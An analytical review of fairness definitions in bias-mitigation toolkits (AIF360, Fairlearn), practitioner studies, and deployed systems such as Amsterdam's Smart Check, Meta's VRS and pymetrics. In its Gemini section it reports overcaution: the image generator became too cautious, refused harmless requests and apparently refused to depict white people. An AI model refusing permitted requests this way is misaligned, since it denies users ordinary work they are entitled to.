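AIF360 and Fairlearn both implement Zhang and colleagues' adversarial debiasing, in which the adversary's inputs determine the definition of fairness. AIF360 describes its version as reducing the adversary's ability "to determine the protected attribute from the predictions". Taken literally, this means the adversary receives only the predictions, which corresponds to demographic parity. None of the ten settings in AIF360's version concerns the definition of fairness.

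The code is different. In version 0.2.3 of AIF360, the adversary receives three numbers for each person:

`[s, s * true_labels, s * (1.0 - true_labels)]`

Here `s` is the classifier's rescaled score, and `true_labels` is 1 if a person's true label is positive and 0 otherwise. If `s` is 0.8, the adversary receives 0.8, 0.8 and 0 for a qualified applicant, and 0.8, 0 and 0.8 for an unqualified one. The adversary can therefore handle the two groups differently, as the equalized odds version requires.

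The audit nevertheless lists this implementation as having a plainly stated notion of fairness, which Defrance and colleagues identify as demographic parity. They examined version 0.6.1, and AIF360's developers could have changed the adversary since version 0.2.3. A reader could not tell from the current documentation, which has the same description and settings as version 0.2.3. The audit recorded whether the documentation contained an answer, but did not check that answer against the code.

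The code also does not determine which notion of fairness a trained model will satisfy. In *Orange Fairness*, Mervič (2023) used the data analysis program Orange to test AIF360's implementation on the census data. The table gives women's rate minus men's, in percentage points.

| Gap | Without debiasing | With debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −17.8 | 0.8 |
| True positive rate | −12.7 | 34.3 |
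| Average of true and false positive rates | −10.1 | 19.0 |

The debiased model comes very close to demographic parity but is further from equalized odds than the ordinary model. Mervič explains that AIF360's implementation tries to make predictions independent of the protected attribute. This explanation fits the description and the results, but not the inputs in version 0.2.3.

One possible reason is that the adversary receives the label only after it has been multiplied by the score. If a person's score is close to zero, all three inputs are close to zero, and the adversary gets little information about that person's label. The classifier can therefore make the adversary's task harder by lowering scores, even when its errors are already equal across groups. Zhang and colleagues' first attempts at equalized odds drifted in the same way. A single test cannot show whether this happened in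 Orange, and Mervič may have used a version with different code.

Lale, a library that provides access to AIF360's methods, repeats AIF360's description almost word for word. Developers who consult both sources may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

Holistic AI's *Adversarial Debiasing* explains how the adversary's inputs determine the definition of fairness, but not which inputs the toolkit's code uses.

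Fairlearn's version is clearer. Its `constraints` setting must be either `demographic_parity` or `equalized_odds`, and the API reference explains what the adversary receives in each case. It has no option for equal opportunity, the third definition that Zhang and colleagues covered. A developer who doesn't set `constraints` gets demographic parity by default.

### Defaults as design choices

A default settles a question for every developer who does not ask it. The next table compares the defaults of the two implementations.

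| Setting | AIF360 | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness notion | No setting | Demographic parity |
| Weight of the adversary's loss | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Passes through the training data | 50 | 1 |
| Classifier's hidden layers | One, with 200 units | None |
| Cases per update | 128 | 32 |

Two developers could both report using "adversarial debiasing with default settings" even though they gave the adversary different information, a different weight and a very different amount of training.

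Some default settings weaken the definition of fairness that another default selects. Fairlearn's adversary, like its classifier, has no hidden layers unless the user adds them. For demographic parity with two groups, such an adversary can only learn whether membership in one group becomes more or less likely as scores rise. If one group's scores cluster in the middle and the other's lie at both extremes, the adversary may detect no difference, even though many thresholds would produce unequal selection rates.

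Defaults are easier to inspect than choices fixed inside the code because the API reference lists them, and users can change them. But a developer who accepts a default leaves no record of it in their program, so someone reading it will see a call to Fairlearn's classifier but no mention of demographic parity. If a later version of the toolkit changed the default, the same program would apply a different definition of fairness.

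The definition of the groups can also be hidden in the code. In version 0.2.3, AIF360 lets the user describe a disadvantaged group by several attributes, but the adversary uses only the first. If a developer specifies Black women by listing race and then sex, the adversary predicts only race, and the code gives no warning. AIF360 also has a second implementation of the method, designed to be compatible with scikit-learn. According to its documentation, this implementation considers every combination of the listed attributes, and uses all the protected attributes in the dataset if the user lists none. The two implementations have the same name and almost the same description, but they can protect different groups.

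### A stated notion and an unequal result

A worked example in Fairlearn's documentation shows that a model can fail to satisfy the definition of fairness its developer chose. *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness* applies adversarial mitigation to the census data, with demographic parity as the goal and sex as the protected attribute. The resulting selection rates are 97.9% for women and 48.5% for men.

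The model predicts an income above $50,000 for about 2% of women and 52% of men, although its selection rates seem to favour women heavily. The example sets the positive class with `pos_label = y[0]`, the label of the first person in the dataset, and does not explain which label that is. Given the accuracy figures, it must be an income of $50,000 or less. Only about 11% of the women in the data earn more than $50,000. If "selected" meant a prediction of high income, a model that selected 98% of women could be right about at most 13% of them, but its accuracy for women is 91%.

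The gap is 49 percentage points whichever class counts as positive, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is about 0.5 when low income is the positive class and 0.04 when high income is.

The 49-point gap is also far larger than the gaps of 18 and 19 points in the unmitigated models that Li and colleagues and Krco and colleagues trained on the census data. Those models differed from the one in Fairlearn's example in other ways, and the example includes no unmitigated model for comparison, but this attempt at mitigation probably made the disparity worse.

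The model in the example is also only slightly more accurate than predicting low income for everybody. It classifies 91% of women and 72% of men correctly. Predicting low income for everybody would be correct for roughly 89% of women and 70% of men, and it would satisfy demographic parity exactly.

Too little training is a plausible cause. According to the text accompanying the example, users should specify the number of passes through the data, but the code leaves it at the default of one. With about 39,000 training cases and 256 cases per update, the model is updated only about 153 times.

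The text also doesn't match the code on how the fairness notion is set. According to the text, the example sets `objective = "demographic_parity"`, but the code contains no such line and relies on the default. The setting is actually called `constraints`. The Fairlearn script that generates the page has the same mismatch. The mistake is harmless here because the default matches the stated goal. A developer who tried to switch to equalized odds by changing `objective` would get an error, because the class has no such setting.

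Fairlearn's developers acknowledge the "large demographic disparity" and warn that adversarial training is difficult. Their longer guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, repeats the task with more passes, a gradually increasing fairness weight and a rule for stopping early. Selection rates are then 74.3% for women and 87.1% for men, so the gap falls to 12.7 points.

But the gap has also changed direction. The tuned model predicts high income for about 26% of women and 13% of men, although men in the data are nearly three times as likely to earn that much. The guide reports the improvement using only the size of the gap, which conceals the reversal. The result also misses the guide's target of a gap below three points. The stopping rule checks that target on the same test data that the guide uses for the final evaluation, so even a model that met it might do worse on new people.

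### Where the information is

Finding a fairness notion in the documentation may take more than one search. Defrance and colleagues found that its location varied between toolkits and even within them. For Fairlearn's adversarial method, the notion is in the user guide, but readers have to work out the guarantee from the API reference. For error-parity, the only information about which groups it can handle is in a notebook and takes expertise to interpret. The audit did not measure how long these searches take.

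Inspection can establish whether a fact is documented, where it appears and whether the code contradicts it, but not whether anyone reads it. A developer could copy Fairlearn's example, run it successfully and never come across the `constraints` setting, because the example's code does not use it. The documentation does not show how many developers work this way.

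## Why the choices go unstated: literature reviews and practitioner studies

Someone who uses a bias mitigation method may not know which definition of fairness the method is meant to satisfy, or why its developers chose that definition. Research papers usually state the definition, but toolkits sometimes omit it. The reason for the choice is harder to find, even in the papers.

### From paper to toolkit

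The three AIF360 implementations without a documented notion of fairness are reweighing, the disparate impact remover and the prejudice remover. The papers that introduced these methods all define what the method aims at, so anyone who worked from them had the definition. These three gaps therefore don't fit the explanation that toolkit maintainers inherit methods whose assumptions nobody wrote down.

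The explanation accounts better for why the reasons go unstated. Kamiran and Calders, for example, had two reasons for wanting equal rates. Both lead to the same weights, so a maintainer who copies the formula passes on neither reason.

The layout of the documentation may also matter. Defrance and colleagues note that AIF360's user guide is identical to its API reference, which lists each function's settings. For all four Fairlearn methods, they found the notion of fairness in a separate user guide, which has room for explanation. The lack of a separate guide could help explain why AIF360 omits some notions that users cannot change, but Defrance and colleagues did not ask the maintainers about the omissions.

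### Writing for experts

A more innocent explanation is that authors omit what they expect readers to know. A specialist who reads that a method makes predictions independent of the protected attribute will recognize this as demographic parity.

The audit by Defrance and colleagues partly supports this. An expert could deduce about half of the information that the documentation did not state plainly, including two of the five fairness notions, but would have to look up the other three in the original papers.

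Even experts can make mistakes when they fill in the gaps. Defrance and colleagues summarized 24 methods and described the disparate impact remover as changing "the values of the labels", but it changes the features and leaves the labels alone. Experts also use the same term differently, as when Madras and colleagues used "equal opportunity" to mean equal false positive rates. These examples do not show how often such errors happen, but they show that writing for experts carries some risk even when only experts read it.

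### Notions treated as interchangeable

Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles from computer science conferences and leading journals in several disciplines to find beliefs that researchers took for granted. One, which they call the equivalence assumption, is that researchers can exchange one notion of fairness for another according to how well each performs. They found no consistent view of what researchers should consider when choosing a notion, or of what the choice would mean for society in the long term.

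One of their examples is a 2017 paper by Quadrianto and Sharmanska, who aimed for a framework "that can handle any definition of fairness". In another, from 2020, Hiranandani and colleagues suggested that choosing a fairness metric is best understood as a special case of choosing an evaluation metric in machine learning.

Switching from demographic parity to equal opportunity may take one line of code, but it can change which applicants get places, as in the example with five possible scores.

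A more charitable reading of the quotations is that researchers build methods that can enforce any notion of fairness because they think the choice matters and want to leave it to the user. Such methods also tend to make the definition more visible, as in the toolkits that Defrance and colleagues audited. Treating notions as interchangeable could therefore explain why researchers give no reason for their choice, but not why the definition goes unnamed in a toolkit.

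Dolata and colleagues did find papers that gave reasons for choosing a definition of fairness, but they thought even these papers hardly considered the consequences of the choice. Some referred to court cases or repeated arguments from philosophy, and others proposed asking the public to choose.

A related belief is that a legal or moral rule can be turned into a formula without losing anything. In a 2019 paper quoted in the review, Bera and colleagues started from the American doctrine of disparate impact, under which a disparity is illegal only if the decision-maker cannot justify it. They worked on clustering, which groups similar cases together, and translated the doctrine into a question about how much the quality of the clusters falls when all protected groups must have roughly equal representation. Their formulation makes equal representation the goal and leaves out the legal question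 of whether there is a good reason for the disparity.

Critics of the technical work have not always identified these choices either. Dolata and colleagues found that many articles written from a social perspective treated algorithmic fairness as a single approach, without examining how its methods and definitions differ. Such researchers often did not look closely enough to notice that a method equalises selection rates rather than error rates, and so did not ask why.

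Dolata and colleagues set out to challenge assumptions, so their review illustrates each one with quotations and does not count how many articles make it. They also say that no single article necessarily makes all of them. The review is therefore good evidence that these assumptions exist in the literature, but weaker evidence of how common they are.

### The portability trap

Selbst and colleagues introduced the term "portability trap" in 2019 for the mistake of assuming that a fairness method designed for one setting will suit another. As Defrance and colleagues explain it, what counts as fair depends so much on context that developers should reuse a method only after making an informed decision that it fits the new case.

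Suppose a developer has code that equalises false positive rates in a pretrial detention tool. A positive prediction means that the defendant will reoffend, so a false positive may send a harmless person to jail. The developer then runs the same code on loan applications, where a positive prediction means that the applicant will repay, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. The code no longer addresses the error that harms applicants most, which is refusing someone who would have repaid. Zafar and colleagues therefore recommended different definitions for the two settings.

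The way researchers test methods encourages this reuse. According to Dolata and colleagues, researchers in most technical studies try a method on several public or artificial datasets, covering unrelated problems such as reoffending, diabetes treatment and credit, and then present the method as widely applicable. A paper that applies the same definition to all of these problems has little room to explain why the definition suits any one of them.

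Dolata and colleagues describe two similar assumptions. One is that a method tested on old data, such as American census records from the 1990s, will work in the future. The other is that a component fair on its own will stay fair inside a larger system. Suppose a fair classifier shortlists 50 men and 50 women, and a separate program then ranks them by years of unbroken employment. If the employer interviews only the top 20, most may be men, even though the classifier met its target.

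Portability plausibly explains why the case for a definition goes unstated, but it cannot account for most of the gaps in toolkit documentation. The other toolkits in the audit also offer methods for use in many settings, yet their documentation has far fewer gaps than AIF360's, so something specific to AIF360 must explain much of the difference.

### Rewards for better scores

Researchers may also leave out their reasons because a paper's success depends on its results. Dolata and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Yao and Huang, who proposed four new fairness metrics and reported that their experiments showed these "can better measure fairness than the baseline". Researchers can test whether a method reduces a metric, but to test whether one metric measures fairness better than another, they must first decide what fairness is.

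Comparing new methods with old ones may have a similar effect. Defrance and colleagues observe that researchers often test new methods against a small set of established ones, most of them from 2016 to 2019. Researchers who want a direct comparison have a reason to adopt the definition of fairness that the older methods used, even if they would have chosen a different one.

These observations are consistent with a culture that rewards scores over justification, but they do not show that this culture causes the omissions. Showing this would require evidence about how referees judge papers or what authors cut from them.

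### Green's argument about "good"

Defrance and colleagues claim that a method's design choices lead it to enforce a specific notion of fairness. They cite Green's *"Good" isn't good enough*, a 2019 paper presented at a workshop on AI for social good.

Green argues that computer scientists who want to do good rely on vague ideas of what is good or bad in society and rarely consider what kind of social change an algorithm will bring about. He compares their approach to a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking next step each time without planning ahead and so can miss the best overall result. In the same way, a series of small technical improvements may not lead to the reform that would help most. TWIML's *AI for Social Good* (2020), which introduces a podcast interview with Green, applies this criticism to research papers as well as to projects.

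Green writes that computer scientists need to examine their political commitments, consider long-term effects and stop ranking technical knowledge above other kinds if they are to reason well about doing good. If he is right, researchers may leave their definition of fairness unexplained because they regard fairness as obviously good and do not notice that choosing a definition means taking a political side.

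The citation of Green only loosely supports the claim in *BiMi Sheets*. Green's abstract discusses politics and social change and does not mention fairness notions. His argument implies that technical choices involve political ones, but the link between a particular penalty or threshold and a particular definition of fairness has to be shown mathematically.

### How practitioners find and choose methods

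Three studies from 2021 and 2022 looked at what people in industry need from fairness toolkits. Lee and Singh compared six toolkits and gathered views through a focus group, an interview and an anonymous survey, so their evidence about practitioners is self-reported. Thirunahari's slides summarising their study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list inadequate documentation and support and poor compatibility with other tools among the problems.

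For *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues asked 20 practitioners to use toolkits to make important decisions in a simulated scenario, then surveyed and interviewed them. Defrance and colleagues cite this study as evidence that practitioners struggle to find methods that suit their task and data, and that they object to the field's focus on classification.

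Deng and colleagues came closest to observing ordinary use. In their 2022 study, participants thought aloud as they learned about and used toolkits, and an anonymous survey explored whether the findings applied more widely. According to Defrance and colleagues, practitioners complained that documentation was often incomplete or too technical. They wanted help relating a toolkit's functions and results to their own situation, which standard software documentation does not offer.

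*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier studies found practitioners sometimes inappropriately redefined their task so that an existing toolkit could handle it. For example, a team that needs to rank applicants might turn the problem into a yes-or-no decision because its bias mitigation method requires one. The method would then equalise selection rates at a single threshold, but the order of the applicants could remain as unequal as before.

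In their own interviews, Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners why they adopted a toolkit. Most answers concerned practical matters, such as compatibility with existing code, regular maintenance and ease of learning, though some practitioners also mentioned transparent documentation and the social questions a toolkit raised. Some chose AIF360 for its compatibility and others chose Fairlearn for the same reason, often without knowing the other toolkit.

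If users choose toolkits this way, maintainers have less reason to explain definitions of fairness. The audit's evidence for this is mixed. Implementation constraints, such as the required programming language, were the best-documented characteristic. But users also need to know which models a method works with, and the documentation was seldom clear about this.

### Thirty practitioners on the same tasks

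In 2022, Balayn and colleagues recruited 30 practitioners, of whom 11 had used Fairlearn, 9 had used AIF360 and 10 had no practical experience with algorithmic fairness. All 30 investigated whether a hospital could predict which patients would return within 30 days, and giving them the same problem makes differences between them easier to interpret. The ten newcomers then had a tutorial on one of the toolkits and did a second task, predicting who would make heavy use of medical services.

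Participants described aloud what they would do, and the researchers supplied prepared code when someone proposed an analysis. The study therefore recorded more than opinions, though participants were not working unaided on a real project.

Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think about fairness unprompted. Afterwards, they discussed trade-offs between metrics and began to consider ways of reducing unfairness. But Balayn and colleagues judged that 12 of the 30 participants took the toolkits at face value. These participants applied every available metric without considering what it meant or whether it suited the task. They accepted a model once certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached certain values.

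| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Participants | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 |
| Some | 9 | 4 |
| Extensive | 11 | 2 |

The trend is as expected, but the groups are small. If experience made no difference, a gap at least this large between the newcomers and the most experienced would still occur about 8% of the time.

One participant said, "So if the toolkit correctly implements techniques, I have faith in it." But a toolkit can implement a method exactly as its inventors described it and still equalise the wrong rates for the task.

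How participants had learned about fairness also seemed to matter. Half of those who had learned about the metrics mainly from code looked at every metric without reflecting on what it meant. All ten who had learned through contact with researchers or interdisciplinary teams judged the metrics by how well they suited the case. The contact may have taught them to do this, or people who already thought critically may have been more likely to seek it out.

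The word "bias" also caused confusion, because some newcomers understood it only as a statistical skew. One gave the example of a machine that adds a particular kind of noise to blood pressure readings. A reader with that meaning in mind could take "bias mitigation" to mean correcting measurements, and would have no reason to look for a definition of fairness.

Eleven of the 20 participants with fairness experience had concerns about toolkits, such as that toolkits narrow people's thinking. One predicted that people would misuse "statistical parity difference", the gap in selection rates between groups, because many do not know its definition. These are opinions about other people's behaviour, but they are consistent with what the researchers saw some participants do.

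The design leaves some doubt about what changed the newcomers' behaviour. Between the two tasks they received a tutorial, but they also answered questions about fairness, and one said the discussion had affected them more than the toolkit. They did not see the warnings in Fairlearn's documentation, which might have made them more cautious.

Balayn and colleagues recruited only unpaid volunteers, some of them through the toolkits' own chat channels. Many took part to learn more about algorithmic harms. Developers with less interest in the subject might question toolkits less often. The study is also less informative about mitigation methods than about fairness metrics, because it did not test whether participants could identify the notion of fairness that a given method is meant to satisfy.

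### Unrecorded choices inside companies

Developers who write their own metrics can also leave the definition unstated. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Practices in Industry*, interviewed 11 machine learning practitioners who built recommender systems at seven large technology companies. These systems choose what to show each user, such as videos, products or job advertisements.

The practitioners said they rarely used definitions from research, which they found hard to adapt. They relied on experience and wrote their own tests, eventually creating more than five new metrics for each project. One described most of these metrics as "intuition-based".

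The standard definitions fit such systems badly. Some practitioners said they had to consider thousands of groups and had too little data on many of them to compare rates. Seven said they had no access to sensitive information such as race or gender. Without it, a developer cannot directly check demographic parity or equalized odds for those groups.

About half the practitioners had difficulty reusing metrics that colleagues had built. They could find the code and its comments, but not an explanation of what the metric was for or when it applied. Yan and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of a tradition of documenting bias work the way companies document code. One practitioner liked the idea of such documentation but was unsure how much detail to include.

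The practitioners also had little time to reduce bias. Nine of the 11 said they spent about 5% of their working time on it, or two hours in a 40-hour week, and the other two spent up to 10%. Most could decide for themselves whether to act on advice from their company's fairness team. They described the legal team's guidance as much clearer, because when the lawyers refused a request for data, they gave reasons and their decision was final.

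These accounts suggest that records are missing inside companies because nobody requires them and few people have time to write them. But the evidence is only what 11 people said about their own work, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have described it as better or worse than it was. The interviews also took place in 2022, three years before publication, so practices may have changed.

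Some companies may prefer not to state their choices. One participant in the study by Balayn and colleagues thought a company would have a problem if it said publicly that it used post-processing methods that change some of a model's outputs, because people would see this as adding bias. The law could give companies a similar motive. If separate thresholds for each group count as disparate treatment, a company that documents them creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

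## Cases from deployed systems

Developers often do not record their definition of fairness, so outsiders can seldom trace a deployed mitigation method from its goal to its effects. They can do so at least partly for four systems: a Dutch welfare model, Meta's system for housing advertisements, a hiring company's screening models and Google's image generator.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can delay payments, and investigators may demand bank statements or visit an applicant's home. Three news organisations examined the project together. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes their analysis, and *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article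 available from the Pulitzer Center, recounts the project's history.

The model scored applicants on 15 features, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations and admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. The table shows how the first model performed on four definitions of fairness.

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
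|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flagged / everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants according to the false discovery rate, but all other applicants according to the other three measures. City officials chose to equalise the false positive share because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency.

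The false positive share is easily confused with the false positive rate, but it is more lenient towards a model that flags a group with many positive labels. It equals

false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones had a positive label. If the model wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would satisfy the city's definition, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would have a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. Biased labels make this worse, because if past investigators found fault with migrants too readily, some wrongly flagged migrants count as correct detections.

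The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, opposed it. The council's members persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, then stopped taking part. In March 2022 they called the experiment disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They objected to profiling applicants at all, so no choice among the four definitions would have satisfied them.

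When the city tested the first model on recent applications, it was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled worth investigating, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and among the rest it did the opposite. The reweighing method of Kamiran and Calders shifts weights in the same direction, but it aims at demographic parity in the training data, not at equal false positive shares.

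The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. As expected, the gap in false discovery rates, the share of flags that are wrong, grew. The new weights made the model less likely to flag non-Western applicants, so those it did flag were more likely to have been flagged correctly, and the opposite happened to Western applicants. The model also became less fair to parents. Lighthouse Reports concludes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. That is a stronger claim than the impossibility theorems support, because two gaps can shrink together, as the gaps in flagging rates and false positive shares probably did here.

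From June to August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, but the rate at which they found problems hardly improved. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

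The excess investigations probably resulted from a cut-off that was too low, since more than half the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants. A higher cut-off would have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The city had tuned its correction to earlier applicants, and those who applied in 2023 may have differed from them. Chance may also have contributed, since a pilot of this size produces few wrongly flagged people in some groups.

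The two accounts differ on whether caseworkers also reviewed the pilot applications. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, which left the city with nothing to compare it to. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human also reviewed each application. An earlier check had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same groups that the model disadvantaged in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, points out that ending the pilot meant returning to the caseworkers' process.

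Amsterdam disclosed far more than most governments do. It answered a public records request with documents and code, and later ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. The journalists had to trust the results, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, was much less informative. The city wrote that the model "treats different groups more equally" than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but nobody can check this without knowing which measure of equality the city meant.

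### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The definition of fairness in Meta's housing advertisements came from a lawsuit. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's algorithms used protected characteristics to decide who saw housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta settled, paid a $115,054 penalty and agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS). The two sides announced numerical targets in January 2023.

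Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out the formula. An impression is one showing of an ad to one user. The delivery ratio is a group's share of an ad's impressions. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ad impressions that Meta showed, over the previous 30 days, to users who fit the advertiser's criteria. Variance is then

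½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

where the sum covers every group. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% but men receive 40% of an ad's impressions, its variance is 10%.

Zero variance is demographic parity measured over impressions rather than people. If women make up half the eligible users but see 60% of all ads because they spend more time on Facebook, the target is for 60% of an ad's impressions to go to women. If the target were 50%, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would meet it exactly.

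The limits on variance are also loose for small groups. If a group with an eligible ratio of 10% received no impressions, the variance would be only 10%, which is within the looser of the settlement's two limits. The next table covers housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions. It gives the share of ads that had to meet each limit and the share that did from May to August 2024, as reported in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

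| Attribute | Limit on variance | Target | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated these percentages from Meta's own totals for each ad. Its results matched Meta's exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Meta estimates race from surnames and postal areas, and Guidehouse found in tests on artificial data that the results were sensitive to the confidence threshold for those estimates.

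Ads compete in an auction for each viewing, and VRS raises or lowers an ad's bid to shift its audience towards the eligible ratios. The model that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the viewer that leaves out race and sex, so it has to rely on whatever in that summary correlates with them.

To test the system from outside, Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, labelling one of each pair as a housing ad to switch VRS on. In the 18 pairs that tested race, variance exceeded 10% every time without VRS and never with it. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with VRS, which makes the low variance under VRS partly a product of the method. Still, the system clearly changed who saw the ads. The audience for one hair-product ad was 60–65% Black without VRS and 43–44% Black with it.

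With VRS, the average ad also reached 9.8% fewer people and cost the advertiser 12% more per person reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it, which is a case of levelling down. The settlement permits this because it sets no minimum number of impressions. Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS did, so the extra cost came from Meta's method rather than from the goal of balanced audiences.

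Imana and colleagues also found that the terms count every ad above the minimum size equally towards the targets, so Meta could comply by balancing mostly small ads. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% received about 79% of the impressions. They do not allege that Meta favours small ads in this way, but Guidehouse's percentages would not show it if it did. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that VRS ignores disability, national origin and combinations of traits, such as race and sex.

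Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it planned to extend VRS beyond housing. It later applied the system to employment and credit ads, though it had no legal obligation to meet any target for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, its audience was 55–60% Black, close to the result without VRS. An advertiser told only that "VRS applies" would not know how strongly it applies.

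The Justice Department said the court's oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced whether the system is still running or whether anyone still reviews it.

### The pymetrics audit

The hiring company pymetrics took its definition of fairness, the four-fifths (80%) rule, from American regulators' employment guidelines, under which a breach is a warning sign of discrimination. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit of whether the company enforced the rule as it said it did.

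Applicants to pymetrics' clients play 12 psychological games, and a model compares their play with that of 50 to 100 successful employees. The company searches for a combination of game features that predicts well and also passes the four-fifths test. It runs the test on a separate set of more than 10,000 players, comparing two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups with cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles of the scores. If no model passes, the company deploys none.

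The auditors examined the source code, the data from one complete project and the records of six others. They found that the code correctly tested for the four-fifths rule and did not use protected attributes as features. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the test by feeding in manipulated employee data. The software did not prevent a data scientist from uploading an untested model, but the company relied on a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer.

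These findings are strong evidence that pymetrics did what it claimed in the summer of 2020, but they do not show that the four-fifths rule was the right standard, because the auditors agreed in advance not to question it. They also agreed not to test combinations of sex and race, which can fail the rule even when sex and race each meet it separately. Suppose women pass at 80% of the men's rate within each race, and Black applicants pass at 80% of the white rate within each sex. Both comparisons meet the rule, but Black women pass at 64% of the rate for white men. The auditors also did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to the job.

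The audit's terms are public, including the contract and the budget. The company, pymetrics, paid through a grant to the auditors' university before it saw the findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the auditors state that the company did not alter the methods or results.

The rule's official standing has since become uncertain. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its guidelines on selection procedures. In mid-2026, the National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The law firm Ogletree describes the agency's agenda as a statement of intent, not a change in the law. Rescinding the guidelines would remove part of the reason for choosing the rule, but software that already enforces it would continue to do so until someone changed it.

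### Google's Gemini image generator

In early February 2024, Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures of people, without announcing a definition of fairness for the feature. Within three weeks, users had found what Gizmodo (2024) describes as images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and an apparent refusal to depict white people, and Google paused the feature.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, the Google executive Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned the system to show a "range of people". Someone who asks for football players, for instance, probably does not want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests.

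The goal resembles demographic parity in that it concerns who appears, regardless of the request's context. But Raghavan did not give target proportions or say how the tuning worked, so nobody outside Google can measure how far the system departed from its goal. The historical images are failures of what Wang and colleagues call difference awareness, because the right answer depended on which groups were present. Variety remains a reasonable default for images of football players, but it was a mistake to apply it without a way to recognise exceptions.

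In a note to staff, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures, according to Michigan Public (2024).

### How the problems came to light

The amount that each organisation disclosed does not predict who found the fault.

| System | What outsiders could examine | Who found the main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Code, documents and results by group | The city, during its pilot |
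| VRS | Formula, targets and reviews | Researchers who ran test ads |
| pymetrics | Code and data, for the auditors only | Nobody, within the agreed scope |
| Gemini | The images | Users |

Gemini's users could see the error in a single image, without any documents. A welfare applicant who is wrongly flagged sees only one case and cannot tell whether the model flags some groups more than others, so disclosure matters most for harms of this kind. In Amsterdam, disclosure let journalists calculate the measures the city had rejected and find a disparity affecting parents that the city had not looked for. Researchers could identify loopholes in Meta's system from its published formula, but they had to buy ads to learn about the costs.

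The causes also differ. Smart Check's problems came mainly from its data, because the labels were of doubtful quality and the training cases were unlike the real applicants. The settlement required Meta to equalise a poorly chosen quantity, and Meta's method then added avoidable drawbacks. Google applied a defensible goal to the wrong requests. Publishing the definition in advance would have helped critics of the settlement more than it would have helped Amsterdam, where everyone involved could already find out the goal.

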